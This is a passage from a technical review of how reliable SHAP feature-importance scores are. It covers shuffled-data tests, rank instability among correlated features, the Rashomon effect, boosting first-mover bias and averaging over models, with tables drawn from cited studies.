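Comparison with shuffled datasets works better for some scores than for others. In the median-split example, the absolute value of r_S is 0.80 in every shuffled dataset, so an informative feature with an r_S of 0.80 would not stand out. The same is true of a linear model with interventional SHAP values, where the absolute value is always 1. SHAP importance works better, because it would be below about 0.06 in 95% of shuffled datasets, compared with 0.40 for the informative feature. The Shapley slope would also work, and its sign gives the direction of the trend. For a forest, r_S might have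 some power, because a real trend can produce a smoother pattern than chance does.

González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction and the Limits of SHAP*, shuffled features instead of the target. The task was to predict which of 199 protein fragments from tumours would provoke an immune response. The features included each fragment's source gene, of which there were 173, and its HLA type, the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment to immune cells.

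In five types of model that gave each gene its own weight, including linear ones, the gene variable received 69% to 82% of the total SHAP importance. In four of the five, it received almost the same share after González shuffled the genes. Removing the variable from all 12 types of model lowered their average balanced accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.714. Inflated importance is therefore not limited to trees. The tree-based models in this study gave the variable less than 4%, probably because each gene had its own yes-or-no column and a split on one column could separate only a case or two.

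A feature can fail this test and still be useful. In the most accurate model, which was linear, HLA type's share was no larger than that of its shuffled version. But removing HLA type after the gene had already been removed lowered that model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. The test compares shares that must add up to 100%, so the gene's inflated share may have hidden HLA type's contribution.

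### What a t-test does differently

Unlike r_S, a t-test accounts for sampling error, because it divides a coefficient by its standard error. In the example with 1,000 cases, the informative feature has a coefficient of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.027, so t is about 18. For the uninformative feature, t is usually between −2 and 2.

The test still produces false positives. At the 5% level, an uninformative feature will look significant in one dataset out of 20, and at least one of seven independent uninformative features will look significant about 30% of the time. The standard error also assumes the linear model is adequate. Retraining a forest on bootstrap resamples, as Xiang and colleagues do for RoSHAP, avoids that assumption and would show how much a Shapley slope varies.

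A similar test is harder to construct for Shapley importance. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) considers a measure of how much each feature helps to predict the target. Unlike a regression coefficient, this importance can't be negative, so the true value for an unimportant feature, zero, is at the edge of the possible range. The usual estimate of the variance then tends towards zero, and a test based on it would give too many false positives. To avoid this, the paper uses separate parts of the data for the two quantities being compared and tests whether the importance exceeds a small threshold δ.

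Even a valid test of this kind wouldn't show that a feature adds anything to the full model. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature can add nothing once all the others are known and still improve predictions from smaller sets of features, which gives it a Shapley importance above zero.

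## How stable Shapley importance rankings are when features are correlated

Features that help predict the target can also have unreliable importance. If two of them carry nearly the same information, retraining the model can reverse their order. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives an example from an ensemble of models trained on the Framingham heart data. In one model, diastolic and systolic blood pressure had the highest SHAP importance. In others they ranked lower, and in some they were at the bottom.

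### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.98 and the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. One model predicts 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another predicts 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂. The models are equally accurate, and their predictions differ by 0.4(x₁ − x₂), which has a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with about 2 for the predictions. But if the features are normally distributed, the interventional SHAP importance of x₁ is 0.96 in the first model and 0.64 in the second.

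Both figures are correct, because one model relies more on x₁ and the other on x₂. Breiman called the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect. It also affects other measures of importance. On their breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 180 of 435 feature pairs were unstable (a flip rate above 10%) by SHAP importance and 396 by permutation importance.

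*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that the problem should disappear with enough data, because if two tree models approach the same best prediction function, their SHAP values must also approach each other. This would shrink the differences in importance, but it wouldn't settle the order of two features with equal effects. Their importances would approach the same number, and whichever was slightly ahead in a given run would still rank first. The paper's supporting experiment found a correlation of 1.000 between the SHAP values of tree models, but only after eliminating the variation from training, which causes the flips.

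### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties if equally valid models disagree about the order:

- **Faithful:** if feature A has a higher importance than feature B in a model, the ranking puts A above B.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same whichever model the analyst happens to have trained.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

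The theorem assumes a condition called the Rashomon property. Under this condition, for any two features A and B in a correlated group, A has higher importance in at least one model and B has higher importance in at least one other.

To prove this, suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks either A above B or B above A. Say it ranks A above B. Because it is stable, it also ranks A above B for a model in which B is more important. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank B above A, which is a contradiction.

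This core result needs no assumption about the type of model, and the researchers checked it with the proof checker Lean. It is also close to a restatement of its premise, since a single ranking can't match two models that disagree. The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix, where they compare the theorem with Arrow's theorem on voting and describe their own case as "trivially impossible". Determining when the Rashomon property holds is harder.

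Caraker and colleagues base their answer on symmetry. Suppose swapping two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Then swapping their roles in any model gives another model that is just as accurate but has the two importances exchanged. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike, each order should occur in half of all runs. This last step assumes that the two importances are never exactly equal, which Caraker and colleagues argue only informally.

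The symmetry argument applies to two uncorrelated features with equal effects, but not to two correlated features with different effects. The paper's summary, that no ranking can have all three properties "when features are collinear" (strongly correlated), is therefore too broad.

### Why high correlation is not enough

The experiments also show that correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. The table gives flip rates for Caraker and colleagues' 50 breast cancer models, whose features are measurements of cell nuclei. In the feature names, "worst" refers to the largest nuclei in a sample.

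| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Worst perimeter and worst area are almost equally important, with average SHAP importances of 0.940 and 0.901, and their flip rate is close to the maximum of 50%. Mean area and mean concave points are also strongly correlated, but one is clearly more important, and their order hardly ever changes.

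An even clearer case comes from 32,581 real Lending Club loans, in which the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important as credit history length, and none of the three correlated pairs in the data was unstable.

Correlation makes each feature's separate contribution harder to estimate, just as it inflates the variance of regression coefficients. Features then need a larger difference in effect to keep their order. When Caraker and colleagues simulated pairs of features whose effects differed by 0.2, the flip rate was 0% at a correlation of 0.7, 19% at 0.8 and 48% at 0.9. However, a second simulation in the same paper, with the same difference and a correlation of 0.9, produced no flips. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how large a difference is enough.

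To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), they found at least one unstable pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counts even if the features in its only unstable pair hardly matter. The share also rises sharply with the number of features, from 12 of 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features to 40 of 43 datasets with 20 or more.

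Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair with a true flip rate of 10%. But the opposite error is also possible, since by their figures a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs, all independent, at least one would appear unstable about 90% of the time.

The result also depends on how the models are trained. The survey's models used a random 80% of the cases and features for each tree. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off in another experiment, all 50 models gave identical rankings because the seed no longer had any effect. A ranking that stays the same across seeds may therefore still change with new data.

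### How boosting and forests divide the credit

Caraker and colleagues' predictions about how unevenly a model divides importance among correlated features need more assumptions than their core theorem does. For boosted trees, they assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that the first feature chosen from a correlated group captures all the signal it shares with the others. Under these assumptions, the first feature should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as each of the others, where ρ is the correlation within the group.

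They tested this by counting splits in simulated data:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The prediction fails badly at high correlations, and at depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. A corrected formula with a fitted constant works better for trees with one split. The paper also gives an infinite ratio for the lasso at any positive correlation, on the grounds that the lasso keeps only one feature from each group. This claim is too strong because a lasso with a small penalty can keep two weakly correlated features.

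#### First-mover bias

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, by the same researchers, examines the cause of the imbalance. Suppose the first boosted tree splits on A, which is correlated with B. The errors left for later trees then contain less of the signal that A and B share, so both features become less useful. The researchers argue that A keeps a slight advantage, so later trees continue to choose it and its lead grows.

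In simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, the top-ranked feature's share of the group's total importance grew as a single model gained trees, but stayed flat in an average of many separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

The growth is clear, but a simple calculation (not a published result) casts doubt on the explanation. Let the target be x₁ + x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, and suppose the first step of boosting removes 0.1x₁. The remaining error has a covariance of 1.80 with x₁ and 1.81 with x₂, so the next step would favor x₂, the unused feature. With linear steps like these, boosting would even out the credit. Trees are not linear and may behave differently, but the argument about shared signal doesn't by itself explain why the first feature would keep its lead.

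Overfitting is another possible cause of unstable rankings. The researchers compared several methods on simulated data with 5,000 cases and 50 features, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between 50 runs. Their own procedure, DASH, averages SHAP values over models chosen to use different features.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
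| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The model with 15,000 trees was the least stable even when the features were uncorrelated, and it also made larger prediction errors than the others. Correlation makes it worse, since its gap from the 30-seed average grows from 0.020 to 0.053. But averaging 30 noisy results improves stability whatever causes the noise, so its success is weak evidence for first-mover bias in particular.

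#### Random forests

A random forest fits its trees independently, so choosing A in one tree doesn't change the target for the next. If A and B are interchangeable, about half the trees will rely more on A and half on B, and averaging over the forest gives them similar credit. Random feature selection evens out the credit further. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio between the two importances approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, but they don't test this.

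Features that share credit evenly can still swap ranks between runs. If A gets 50.5% of the pair's importance in one forest and 49.5% in the next, the order reverses although the importance of each feature has hardly changed. At a correlation of 0.9 in the first-mover study, forests had a rank correlation of 0.978 between runs, as high as that of averaged boosted trees. But the agreement between their top five features was only 0.375, compared with 0.863 for DASH. In Balfaqih and Arief's freight data, the forest's top five features were nearly as stable as those of the boosted trees, but a neural network's had an average overlap of only 0.38.

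Gerstorfer and colleagues calculated their trends from random forests, so the flip rates for boosted trees don't apply directly to their results.

### Averaging over many models

The simplest remedy is to train several models with different seeds and average each feature's SHAP importance. If the runs are independent, averaging M of them divides the noise by √M, so the flip rate falls to

Φ(−√M × gap/noise),

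where the gap and the noise are those of single models, as in the earlier formula for the flip rate. Bringing the flip rate down to 5% takes about 2.71 × (noise/gap)² models.

On real data, averaging over seeds raised the rank correlation between runs from 0.376 to 0.862 for breast cancer and from 0.840 to 0.924 for superconductors. DASH raised it to 0.925 and 0.964. The baseline was the best of 30 tuned models, whose settings could change from run to run, so these gains are probably larger than those from averaging a model with fixed settings. Averaging also works less well when effects are curved or features interact. In a simulation of this kind with a feature correlation of 0.9, the average over seeds reached only 0.857 and DASH 0.887.

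Caraker and colleagues write that averaging 25 or more models reduces the flip rate to below 1%, but their tables don't support this as a general rule. In one simulation, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3.1–3.8%. In Taiwanese credit card data, the average flip rate with 25 models was 4%, and the rate for one pair of monthly bills was still 16%.

The most unstable breast cancer pair, worst perimeter and worst area, has a gap of about 0.15 times the noise. The next table compares the pair's reported flip rates with the formula's predictions.

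| Models averaged | Reported flip rate | Flip rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% |
| 50 | 0% | 14% |
| 120 | – | 5% |

The flip rate of zero for 50 models is misleading because the researchers trained only 50, so every average of 50 presumably used all of them and had to give the same order. A new set of 50 models could still reverse that order. Based on the formula, the analyst would probably need about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%.

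#### The price of a stable ranking

If two features have exactly the same expected importance, no number of models will settle their order, so the analyst has to report a tie. Averaging avoids the theorem by allowing such ties, which make the ranking incomplete. In practice, two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as tied if the difference between its averages is less than 1.96 standard errors. Such a tie may only mean that the analyst trained too few models, because a small real difference can become significant with more.

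Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, report only the feature comparisons that hold in all sufficiently accurate models, instead of averaging across models. They trained five neural networks on simulated data with four features. The data and the input they explained were symmetric in x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0.75. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and one ranked x₁ above x₂. That network had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to discard its ranking. Their method leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered but places both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄.

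Averaging also makes explanations less faithful to the model in use. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 models evaluated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have had a different main reason for refusal depending on the model. Averaging gives every applicant a consistent reason, and the researchers recommend it for the notices that lenders must send. But a bank normally decides with one model, and the applicant needs to know what mattered most in that model, which may not be the averaged reason.

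### A flip in rank is not a flip in trend

Two features can swap importance ranks while both trends stay positive. In the example with predictions of 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂, the importance ranking reverses, but the interventional r_S is 1 for both features in both models.

Sampling error can also affect ranks and signs very differently, because a feature's rank depends on the gap between its coefficient and the others, while its sign depends only on how far its own coefficient is from zero. Suppose two standardised features with a correlation of 0.98 both have a true coefficient of 0.5, and we fit a regression to 1,000 cases with a noise standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, each feature has the larger estimated coefficient in half of all samples. But the standard error of each coefficient is 0.16, so a given estimate is negative in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

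A feature's rank can also stay the same while the sign of its trend changes. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1.00 and 0.02, the weaker feature ranked last in all five resamples but had a negative sign in two of them. A low flip rate for ranks is therefore little evidence that the trends of weak features are stable.

Across the five networks trained by Laberge and colleagues, the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ also changed order but not sign. Their means were 3.90 and 4.65, and their variances were 0.34 and 0.46. In any set of five numbers, every number is within two standard deviations of the mean, so both features had SHAP values above 2.7 in every network. This example concerns the SHAP values for one input, not a trend over a dataset.

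In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained boosted trees and neural networks five times each to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate and which would be readmitted. They then measured how well the signs of the SHAP values agreed for individual patients.

| Features compared | Readmission | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|
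| Most important feature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Top five | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All features | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Signs were much more consistent for the most important features than for the rest. It is unclear whether the figures compare repeated runs of one type of model or the two types with each other. The 0.41 is also hard to interpret, because two sets of random signs would agree half the time. The calculation may have required agreement across more than two models, or counted SHAP values of zero as disagreements.

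Even a clear figure of this kind wouldn't measure the stability of a trend. In a linear model, a patient whose value for a feature is close to average has a SHAP value close to zero for that feature. A small change in the model or in the average can reverse the sign of that SHAP value, even though SHAP values still rise with the feature across all patients.

*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) reports a "SHAP-weighted sign agreement" of 0.831 for main effects and 0.549 for interactions between genotype and environment in multi-year field trials. The signs are those of regression coefficients, and SHAP importance only determines the weight each one gets.

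No published study appears to report how often the sign of r_S or the Shapley slope changes when an analyst retrains a model. The closest evidence is Gerstorfer and colleagues' standard deviations over 100 resamples, which describe the spread of each trend but not how often its sign changes. Anyone who trains 25 models to average their feature importances could collect this evidence with almost no extra work by calculating each feature's Shapley slope in every model and counting how many of the slopes are positive.
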